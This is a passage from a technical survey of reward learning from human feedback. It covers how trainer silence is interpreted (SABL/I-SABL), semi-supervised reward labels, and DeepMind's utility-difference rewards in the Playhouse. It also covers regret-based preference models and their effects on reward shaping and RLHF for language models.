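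Their first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), uses these probabilities to update its belief about which action the trainer wants in each situation. With four possible actions, each starts with a 25% chance of being the right one. If the agent tries one and the trainer in the example, who mostly withholds criticism, stays silent, that chance falls to about 7%. If the trainer mostly withheld praise instead, silence would raise it to about 60%. An explicit reward would raise it from 25% to 75% with either trainer, because the trainer's habits affect how often they press a key but not what a press means.

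SABL needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. I-SABL, the inferring version, starts with every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ equally likely and learns which ones fit. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the algorithm can check whether this trainer tends to go silent after right or wrong actions, and apply the answer elsewhere. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

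α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where α and β are averages over the possible habits, weighted by how well each fits the record so far. The sign of β depends on the trainer. For the one who mostly withholds criticism, if the habits were known exactly, α would be ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and β would be ln(0.18/0.82), about −1.5. Each silence would therefore count as roughly 0.7 of a punishment. For the trainer with the opposite habits, it would count as 0.7 of a reward.

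### Results with people and with simulated trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online and first reported the experiments in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when to stop.

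The first study compared SABL with two algorithms that averaged rewards of +1 and −1. One skipped silent steps and the other counted them as 0, which gradually pulls the average of a praised action back towards 0 if the trainer stops praising it. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the algorithm that skipped silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0. This gap is weak evidence about how to treat silence, because SABL ignored silence too. The researchers had set it to assume that trainers were as likely to stay silent after a correct action as after a wrong one. SABL also used only the last press when a trainer pressed several times after one action, so that people could correct a slip, while the other two algorithms added up all the presses.

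The second study is a better test of interpreting the trainer's silence because it compared SABL with I-SABL. Of the 43 people who took part, 26 finished training at least one agent. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Both took about the same time to get half or three-quarters of the task right. I-SABL did better only later, when it had enough explicit feedback to infer the trainer's habits.

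To see what a wrong assumption costs, Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible tasks. The numbers below are the average steps until the algorithm identified the right task:

| Trainer's habit | SABL assuming equal habits | SABL assuming mostly praise | SABL assuming mostly criticism | I-SABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 44.4 |
| Mostly praises | 152.8 | 65.0 | Usually failed | 68.7 |
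| Mostly criticises | 190.9 | Usually failed | 51.3 | 76.2 |

When the trainer mostly rewarded or mostly punished, an agent that ignored silence learned more slowly, but it still learned. Assuming the opposite habit usually made learning fail, because the agent treated silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL never did much worse than the version with the correct assumption. However, the simulated trainers followed the algorithms' model of a trainer exactly, which no real trainer does.

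### Habits differ between groups and change over time

In the two studies above, which recruited partly from dog-training forums, Loftin and colleagues found that trainers mostly praised and rarely punished in 125 of 227 sessions. Trainers gave both kinds of feedback in 93 sessions, mostly punished in 6 and rarely responded in 3. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people gave both kinds of feedback in 446 of 519 sessions and mostly praised in 59. Those sessions covered four versions of the task, in which the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, and its appearance made no significant difference. A rule for interpreting silence that was tuned on the first group would therefore suit most Mechanical Turk workers badly.

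Nearly all trainers with a lopsided habit withheld punishment, which makes silence a sign of error. Cederborg and colleagues, however, found that reading silence as approval worked better. Both results can hold because the chance that an unjudged action was right also depends on how often the agent is right. The trainer described earlier is silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If only a quarter of the agent's actions are right, as when it picks at random among four, about 7% of the actions met with silence are right. If 90% of its actions are right, that share rises to about 66%. The dog in the online studies started with no knowledge of the task, while the Pac-Man videos showed fairly competent play.

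Trainers' habits can also shift within a session. In the first online study, the trainer kept the same broad habit from the first half to the second in 84.7% of sessions, but in 6.9% the trainer went from mostly praising to giving both kinds of feedback. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first and then only some, while always ignoring mistakes. By the end, this person's silence could follow a right or wrong action. I-SABL assumes fixed habits, so its early estimate of such a trainer's habits would lead to errors later.

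Teachers give feedback differently even when they have to score every move. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people watch the same moves by a robot playing Set, a game of finding three matching cards among twelve, and score each move from 1 to 10. For failed attempts, some people gave partial credit for cards that belonged to the solution, some for cards that fitted more of the game's matching rules, and most for both.

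The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores and used it to label millions of boards from an eight-card version of the game for a neural network. The networks solved between 3.2% and 100% of new boards, depending on whose formula supplied the labels. People familiar with machine learning, AI or the game were not significantly better teachers. The formulas extended each person's scores far beyond the moves they had seen, so the range may exaggerate the differences between people. Still, every formula gave consistent partial credit, and some still produced poor labels. A learner that interprets each person's silence correctly may still need to interpret their scores.

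### Recordings with few labels

In robotics, most unlabelled steps are ones nobody has watched. A laboratory might have thousands of recorded attempts at a task but time to annotate only a few dozen. The missing labels are then not evidence of a trainer's opinion, but a reward model can still learn from these steps if the designer assumes something about them.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) assumed that all unannotated episodes were failures. They used four tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting an object into a box, with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. In one experiment, they gave the reward model correct labels for every step of 16 to 47 successful episodes, 1 where the task was solved and 0 elsewhere. They labelled every step of the unannotated episodes 0, although some of those episodes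 also ended in success. An agent trained on the resulting rewards performed almost as well as one trained on the true rewards.

Agents trained without the unannotated episodes did much worse on most tasks, and seldom caught up even with eight times as many annotations. The false zeros probably did little harm because 0 was the right label for most steps. Episodes could last 400 steps and stopped 20 steps after the robot solved the task. On a task where the robot has to hold a good position for most of an episode, assuming 0 would be wrong far more often.

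Konyushkova and colleagues also tried to do without step-by-step annotations. They took 181 to 371 episodes known to be successful and assumed that the solved part began at the same fixed time in each. Steps after that time got a 1, while earlier steps and all steps in the unlabelled episodes got a 0. To correct the resulting errors, they split the recordings in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used each model to relabel the half it had not seen, trained new models on those labels, and repeated the process. A successful step that started with a 0 could get a higher label if it resembled successes in the other half. Among methods that used only a list of successful episodes, this was one of the best on all four tasks. A simpler method gave every step of a successful episode a 1 and every other step a 0, and trained the agent directly on those numbers. On two of the tasks,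 it did worse than simply imitating the successful episodes.

The damage from wrong labels also depends on the learning algorithm. The agents above used CRR, which mostly imitates recorded actions and uses the rewards to decide which ones to imitate more. D4PG, which relies more directly on the rewards, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true rewards but failed completely with a learned reward model. All the annotations came from the simulator, so the experiments do not show how well the methods work when human annotators make mistakes.

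### Labelling poor behaviour with the lowest reward

A low label is easier to justify when the designer has reason to think the recorded behaviour is bad. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) let simulated robots move at random for 50,000 steps and labelled every step with the task's minimum reward, usually 0. They trained a reward model on these labels before anyone gave feedback. They also put the steps into the agent's memory and let it practise briefly, so that its behaviour changed and people would not spend time judging more random movement. Training then continued with human feedback as usual. They call the method sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP).

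Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing algorithms that learn from comparisons of clips and tested each on nine tasks, with a program making the comparisons. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 cases, and never made either significantly worse. They then had 16 people compare two-second clips of a simulated pendulum or of a cart balancing a pole. With only 40 or 48 comparisons per run, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE, one of the four algorithms, on at least one of the two measures in each task.

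The researchers acknowledge that the labels are biased but argue that the bias is small, because random movement earns almost nothing. Their measurements support this better for some tasks than others. In Cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot has to run, no random step earned more than 0.007 out of a possible 1. In Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot has to walk, random steps earned anything from 0 to 0.9997, so the reward model was first trained to treat some nearly perfect steps as worthless. SDP still improved learning on that task when the feedback came as ratings, perhaps because the later ratings retrained the same reward model and could correct what it had learned from the first labels.

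## Marks of progress and setback turned into per-step rewards

A designer can reward the step where a "good" mark falls. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) instead treats each mark as a comparison. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the situation after it to the situation before it. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons to produce a score, called the utility, and used the change in that score as the agent's reward. An agent that picks up an object and then drops it loses what it gained, provided the reward model has learned that dropping the object is a setback.

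### Marks on five-minute episodes

The team worked in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with furniture and movable objects. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, responds. An agent first learned the solver's role by imitating people. People then acted as setters for the agent, and raters marked moments of progress and setback in recordings of the five-minute episodes.

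Raters were to give a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the solver was told to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, it deserved a positive mark for each of three steps: picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It deserved a negative mark for picking up something else or knocking objects over. For instructions that involved dialogue, raters marked everything the solver said.

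The dataset contains 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, or about one every 21 seconds. Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2. Some recordings showed a person in the solver's role, or a person taking over when the agent failed, so the raters also saw long stretches of good behaviour and mistakes being corrected.

Two moments in the same episode are much easier to compare than two whole episodes, which can differ in the layout of the house, the conversation and the task, so the team did not ask raters to compare whole episodes. Starting both episodes from the same situation would help, but that is difficult with real robots, and long interactions diverge anyway.

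### From marks to a utility

The team calls its method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling, because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to different times in one episode. A neural network assigns a utility U(xₜ) to everything the solver has seen and heard up to step t. Training takes pairs of moments from an episode and looks at the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the later moment counts as better.
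- If all the marks are negative, the earlier moment counts as better.
- If there are marks of both signs, the team drops the pair.
- If there are no marks, the two utilities should be equal.

Suppose a solver picks up the duck at 20 seconds (positive), walks into the wrong room at 40 seconds (negative) and puts the duck on the right shelf at 70 seconds (positive). The situation at 30 seconds then counts as better than those at 10 and 50 seconds, and the situation at 80 seconds counts as better than the one at 50. There are both positive and negative marks between 10 and 80 seconds, so this episode provides no direct comparison between the start and the finished task. The model has to learn how those two compare from other pairs and other episodes.

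The predicted chance that a rater prefers the later moment is σ(U(later) − U(earlier)). The appendix gives these penalties for each pair:

only positive marks: −ln σ(U(later) − U(earlier))

only negative marks: −ln σ(U(earlier) − U(later))

no marks: C · (U(later) − U(earlier))²

The last line treats a lack of feedback as meaning that nothing got better or worse. The paper's main text does not mention this rule, and the appendix gives no value for C, which sets how strongly the rule applies.

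The main text also prints the loss with a different sign. For a pair with marks of one sign, it gives

ln σ(U(worse) − U(better))

Maximising this quantity would teach the model to give the worse moment the higher utility. Minimising it moves the utilities in the right direction, but the printed loss has no lower limit. If the model gives the rater's choice a 73% chance, the appendix penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and the printed loss is ln 0.27, about −1.31. As that chance approaches 100%, the appendix penalty approaches 0, while the printed loss keeps falling. Training on the printed loss would push hardest on the pairs the model already predicts correctly. The appendix version is the standard one and presumably the one the team used.

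The team also created artificial mistakes. With a probability of 0.33 per episode, they made a negative example by swapping the setter's instruction for one from another episode, or by replacing something the solver said with an unrelated utterance. These examples train the model to base utility on whether the solver's behaviour fits the request, not just on whether its movements look competent.

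### Rewarding the change in utility

The per-step reward is the change in utility from one step to the next:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Without discounting, the rewards over n steps form a telescoping sum, in which every utility except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁) = Uₙ − U₀

Here Uₜ is short for U(xₜ). The agent cannot affect U₀, so it maximises its return by ending the episode with the highest utility it can reach.

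Comparisons cannot determine where zero is on the utility scale. Taking differences also makes this harmless, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences, and therefore the rewards, unchanged.

Without the subtraction, a reward of +1 for every positive mark can favor an agent that repeats a step over one that finishes the task. Suppose a rater marks each time an agent picks up an object and the moment when it places the object on the shelf, but leaves the drops unmarked. An agent that picks up the object three times receives 3, while one that picks it up once and places it on the shelf receives 2. Dropping the object and picking it up again forms a positive circuit, because each repetition adds reward. With the subtraction, if the utility is 0 with the object on the floor, 1 with it in hand and 2 with it on the shelf, the first agent receives +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, for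 a total of 1, and the agent that finishes the task still receives 2.

This works only if the model has learned that a drop lowers the utility, which it can do from other episodes where raters marked drops as setbacks. Where raters missed a drop, the rule for unmarked pairs pulls the utilities before and after it closer together, which weakens the penalty for dropping. *Event2Reward* (2026), which describes a method for training robots on predicted progress, likewise warns that predictions must fall when the robot loses something it had achieved, or they will produce misleading positive rewards.

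Rewarding the utility itself at every step would encourage the agent to linger. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reports a similar result in mountain car, where agents earned a bonus at each step for their current distance from the bottom of the valley. These agents got further up the slopes early in training but eventually learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the bonuses.

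### What discounting changes

The sum reduces to Uₙ − U₀ only if γ is 1, and the team trained its agents at γ = 0.96. Multiplying each reward by its discount and collecting the terms gives

return = −U₀ + (1 − γ)(U₁ + γU₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Uₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹Uₙ

The utilities along the way now count too, and early ones count most, so the agent does best by reaching a high utility quickly and staying there. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), on training robot arms with predicted progress, derives the equivalent result for tasks without an end. It argues that this kind of reward encourages stagnation, because an agent may stay in a safe state with high progress rather than risk an attempt to finish.

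Discounting can also discourage a necessary detour. Suppose an agent is holding an object, a state with utility 1, and has to put it down to clear a space on the shelf. This lowers the utility to 0, and finishing the task later raises it to 2. Without discounting, the detour earns −1 + 2 = 1 however long it takes. At γ = 0.96, if the whole gain arrives k steps after the loss, the detour earns −1 + 2 × 0.96ᵏ, which is negative once k reaches 17. An agent that takes four steps a second reaches that point in about four seconds.

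The team warns that the marks themselves can make an agent similarly short-sighted. Raters may judge what is easy to see at each moment, and the method treats all marks as equally important. An agent might therefore avoid an action that raters have often marked as a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

*Robo-Dopamine* and *Event2Reward* instead add the potential-based form, γU(next) − U(now), to a separate task reward, which leaves the best policy for that reward unchanged. The Interactive Agents Team had no separate reward, so with this form the return over n steps would have been γⁿUₙ − U₀. At the same assumed rate of four steps a second, a five-minute episode has 1,200 steps, and 0.96¹²⁰⁰ is practically zero, so every policy would earn almost the same return and the agent would have almost nothing to learn from. The team's plain differences do give the agent something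 to learn from, but at γ = 0.96 they don't reward exactly the final utility.

*Tev* (2026), on training agents for long computer-based tasks, deliberately gives up the guarantee to reward partial progress, but it requires any attempt that passes the final check to score higher than any attempt that fails. Robotics research still uses plain differences. *Grana* (2026) sums them over short sequences of actions, with discounting, to train robot arms from recorded data.

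### When utility depends on the whole history

The Playhouse utility depends on the whole episode so far, not just on the current state of the house. The history is needed because the setter may have given the instruction a minute ago, and a correct answer to a question doesn't change anything in the house. The sum still telescopes, because the intermediate utilities cancel regardless of what they depend on. But two agents can leave the house in the same state and finish with different utilities.

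If utility depended only on the current state, picking up an object and dropping it again would return the utility to its starting value, so the undiscounted rewards would sum to zero. A utility based on the history can stay higher after the drop. If a rater marks three pick-ups as progress and no drops as setbacks, every moment after the third pick-up counts as better than every moment before the first, and the model can fit these comparisons by raising the utility with each pick-up. The agent could then earn reward for repeated pick-ups.

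*BAMDP Shaping* gives the example of a utility for mountain car that never falls, the furthest the car has ever been from the bottom of the valley. The car keeps its credit when it rolls back to build up speed. In the Playhouse, the same property would let a solver keep its credit for an object it had dropped. The team does not test how much its learned utility for a state depends on the route taken to it.

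### Results and separate tests

To train the agent, the team replayed setters' recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. They used the learned rewards and also continued to train the agent to imitate people. A recorded setter cannot react to the agent, so the agent could not learn to ask a question and use the answer.

Agents trained this way did better than those trained by imitation alone on all six scripted tasks, which a program checked. When told to put one object next to another, they succeeded about twice as often. People also judged the agents on 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. With ten attempts per scenario, the agents trained with feedback succeeded significantly more often than those trained by imitation, including an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on programmed rewards for the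 six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on the scenarios that people judged.

In live five-minute sessions, setters gave 3.5 instructions on average and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The agent trained with feedback succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, and Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) also gives 92%. These percentages imply that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

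Repeating the process improved the agent further on one task, building towers. The team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and trained again. According to Google DeepMind, the success rate rose from 28% with imitation to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, while people succeeded 61% of the time. The second round added more data as well as marks on the newer agent's behaviour, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

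These results show that the whole process worked, but only one experiment compared different ways of processing the same marks. In that experiment, an alternative model predicted at each step whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none. The team sampled from these predictions and used the sampled value (+1, −1 or 0) directly as the reward. The resulting agent did better than imitation alone but significantly worse than the agent trained on utility differences, both on the scripted placing task and on the human-judged scenarios.

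This is the closest the team came to comparing rewards for individual marks with rewards for changes in utility. However, the alternative also had to predict the exact timing of rare marks, sampled its rewards at random and used its own earlier predictions as input. Any of these could explain why it did worse. A cleaner test would keep the fitted utility and change only how the designer turns it into a reward.

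The team reports no separate tests of dropping pairs with mixed marks, keeping utility constant across unmarked periods, adding artificial mistakes or setting γ to 0.96. It found that the reward model benefited from also learning to imitate people and to match images with language, but gives no figures. The gains were larger for moving around and handling objects than for answering questions, and the experiments do not show whether any of these choices contributed to that difference.

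## Comparisons of short clips read as sums of reward or as regret

When someone picks the better of two clips, the designer has to decide what the choice was based on. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps, and most later systems do the same. Researchers call this sum the clip's partial return because it leaves out everything that happens after the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. They propose replacing the sum with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available decisions.

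Both preference models use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in what goes into it:

partial return: P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B)

regret: P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

If every action has a certain outcome, a clip's regret is

regret = V*(first state) − (sum of rewards + V*(last state))

V*(s) is the highest return available from state s. The first term is the best total the agent could have reached from the start of the clip, and the bracket is the best total it can still reach given its actions in the clip. Regret is 0 if every decision in the clip is optimal and positive otherwise.

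Suppose every step in a maze gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and two clips start five steps from the goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

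The partial return model can also predict that people will choose the worse clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops just before the crash. A second car is about to crash when its clip starts, but ends up with only a scrape. The scrape gives the second clip a negative sum, while the first has a sum of 0, so the model favours the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −5, and that the second driver could not have avoided the scrape. The first clip's regret is then 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, and the second's is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

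When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above would count bad luck as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a single step as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. If an overpriced lottery ticket wins, buying it has a high partial return but still has positive regret.

The two models make the same predictions if outcomes are certain and both clips run from the same starting state to the end of the episode. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for short clips.

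### What the comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues first asked which model would be more useful if people followed it exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons made according to it always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. People who follow this model rank clips with zero regret highest. Those clips contain only optimal actions, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in every state.

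Under the partial return model, people's preferences don't always determine the reward function. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. People who always choose the larger sum will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so their choices don't determine whether the agent should take it. If people sometimes chose the smaller sum, and did so more often when the sums were close, the frequencies of their choices would determine the size of the prize. Under the regret model, people would prefer the gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

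Random variation in people's choices doesn't help with the other two problems. Comparisons between clips of equal length still can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and that constant matters when episodes differ in length. Under the regret model, such a constant can affect people's choices, because regret depends on which actions are best. If each clip is a single step long, its partial return is just the immediate reward, so the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor.

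To see how much this matters with limited data, Knox and colleagues generated 100 small grid tasks and had a program compare clips of three random actions. Each model learned a reward function from comparisons made according to that model. The researchers counted the resulting behaviour as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret model reached this level on more tasks at every dataset size, with and without random variation in the choices. These tests measure how informative people's choices would be if they followed each model, not which model people actually follow.

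### Which model predicts people's choices

For the human study, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. They described all rewards as money. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock cost another $1. The episode ended when the van reached the destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which lost $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

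The regret model predicted the choices better. Its average penalty on comparisons held out from fitting was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices very well. Their penalties are equivalent to always giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return. Knox and colleagues had designed the task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move often wasn't, which makes it harder for people to judge by regret.

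They also checked whether the start and end of a clip mattered separately from the sum. Among pairs whose sums differed by the same amount, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs with enough data to test.

Knox and colleagues then divided the human comparisons into training sets of different sizes and learned reward functions from each set. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal behaviour, although the regret model's average return was almost always slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

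The partial return model did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had added solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it led to worse behaviour than moving at random. In these extra pairs, one clip ended early because the van had reached the destination or a sheep. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the sum of a three-step clip more than that of a one-step clip, so such pairs limit which constants fit the data.

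### Estimating regret during training

Calculating a partial return only requires adding up the rewards in a clip. Calculating regret also requires V*, the best return available from a state, which depends on the reward function the algorithm is still learning. Each adjustment to that function can change the best policy, so calculating regret exactly would mean solving the whole task again after every adjustment.

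Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of road or the presence of a coin. Before learning starts, they generate random reward functions, find the best policy for each, and calculate how much of each feature that policy is expected to encounter from every state. Multiplying these totals by the current weights and adding the results gives each policy's value without new planning. The highest of these values is the estimate of V*.

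Suppose one stored policy reaches the destination over six cells of ordinary road, and another over two cells of ordinary road and three of brick. If each cell of ordinary road gives a reward of −1, each cell of brick −2 and the destination 50, the two routes are worth 44 and 42, and the estimate is the larger value, 44. If the learned reward for brick then rises to −1, the second route is worth 45, and the estimate rises to 45. The algorithm uses a smoothed version of the maximum so that it can adjust the weights by gradient descent.

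The estimate can be too low if none of the stored policies is good under the learned reward. The method also requires someone to list the relevant features in advance, which is feasible for a grid of roads and sheep but much harder for video or text. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method, avoids the problem by using the regret model to learn a policy without first learning a reward function.

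### Optimal advantage used as a reward

Most systems still assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what such a system learns if people actually judge by regret. The answer involves the optimal advantage of an action:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Unlike the advantage in COACH, which compares an action with the agent's current behaviour, the optimal advantage compares it with the best action available. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. A clip's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret model can also take this form:

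P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of optimal advantages in A − sum of optimal advantages in B)

The regret model is the partial return formula with optimal advantages in place of rewards. An algorithm that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the sums over each clip explain people's choices. If people judge by regret, these numbers approximate optimal advantages, and the agent then trains on them as if they were rewards.

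Using exact optimal advantages as rewards leaves the best policy the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The highest optimal advantage in every state is 0, so an agent that adds them up can never earn more than 0, and it earns 0 only by taking an optimal action at every step. This is a case of potential-based shaping in which each state's potential is V*.

This shaping can speed up learning because the best action already gets the highest immediate reward. In 100 grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true reward. But an agent that knows the advantages doesn't need to plan ahead, since it can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

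The learned advantages are only approximate, so the highest one in a state may not be exactly 0. Suppose every step has a reward of −0.01 and the agent should head for a goal. A step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, and a step away has one of −0.02. If the learned advantages are all 0.02 too high and are used as rewards, a step forward gives 0.02 and a step back gives 0. Going back and forth then adds 0.02 each time, so without discounting, an agent that maximises total reward will never finish. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state still walks to the goal, because 0.02 is greater than 0.

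Errors in the other direction can make an agent end an episode that it should continue. For example, suppose a patrol robot should keep circling a building, so each step has an optimal advantage of 0. If the learned value of each step is 0.02 too low, the errors add up, and patrolling forever has a return of minus infinity. The agent will then prefer any way of ending the episode, even a crash with a learned value of −50.

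Knox and colleagues tested this account on 90 small grid tasks, using comparisons that a program made according to regret. In 1,080 training runs, they compared agents that added up the learned values with agents that picked the highest value in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better, and in the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these tasks, but Knox and colleagues still advise caution because nobody has worked out what determines that sign.

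As a partial remedy, Knox and colleagues suggest treating a finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward of 0. Clips that include these extra steps give the algorithm a fixed zero to compare other steps with. This brought the highest learned value in each state significantly closer to 0 at every dataset size, though not all the way. Shifting the values in each state so that the highest is exactly 0 removed the difference between the two kinds of agent. But they don't recommend this shift in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return.

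### Comparisons of single replies

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Usually, a person reads a conversation and picks the better of two replies. Each reply counts as one action, so the "clip" is one step long. Training then pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Only the current reply's score counts, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between turns of the conversation.

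Choosing the reply with the highest score is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good question early in a conversation may only help several turns later, and comparisons of single replies can't show how much later turns should count. If people judge by regret, the score approximates the optimal advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then correct for any discount factor. Both interpretations of the score use the same code.

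This explains why the procedure could work despite a questionable assumption, but it doesn't show that raters judge replies this way. They would have to anticipate how a conversation is likely to develop after each reply. The distinction would matter in practice if a developer added up scores over several turns, because the sum would have the problems with loops and endings described above.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds regret into the training method by using negative regret as the score in the preference formula. It argues that people judge a reply against what could have been written in the same context. The resulting update resembles direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

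### Training people to fit the model

A designer can try to get people to compare clips the way a formula assumes, instead of choosing a formula that fits how they already compare them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that tried this, four of them with the delivery van or a variation on it. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers tried to steer towards different preference models.

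In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret next to the clip but were not told to use it. A designer could not do this in practice, because it requires already knowing the reward function. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named that quantity. In the third, people received the same training but then made judgments in a different task, with a spaceship and new rewards.

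In the last two experiments, the groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The fifth experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random other tunnel. This let the researchers separate regret from the change in expected return, which is the sum of rewards plus the change in V* over the clip and, unlike regret, includes good and bad luck. To encourage judgements by the change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

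The table gives the percentage of choices that the target model predicted correctly when the researchers assumed that people always choose the clip it rates higher:

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
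| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
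| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The six gains of more than 6 percentage points were statistically significant, and the other four changes were not. Showing people the numbers and training them had large effects. Rewording the question had a moderate effect for partial return and no clear effect for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training did not carry over to the spaceship task because people were tired. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and were less confident that they could work out the quantity.

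The smaller experiments have two weaknesses. Their significance tests treat hundreds of comparisons as independent observations, although only 9 or 10 people per group made them. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

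Participants in the control groups made their choices without any steering. Regret predicted those choices better than partial return did in all four experiments without tunnels, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from ties, because short clips often have equal sums of reward and the partial return model then predicts no preference. The results support the 2022 finding with new participants, but the research teams overlap, and every task was a small grid with rewards that the researchers had explained in advance.

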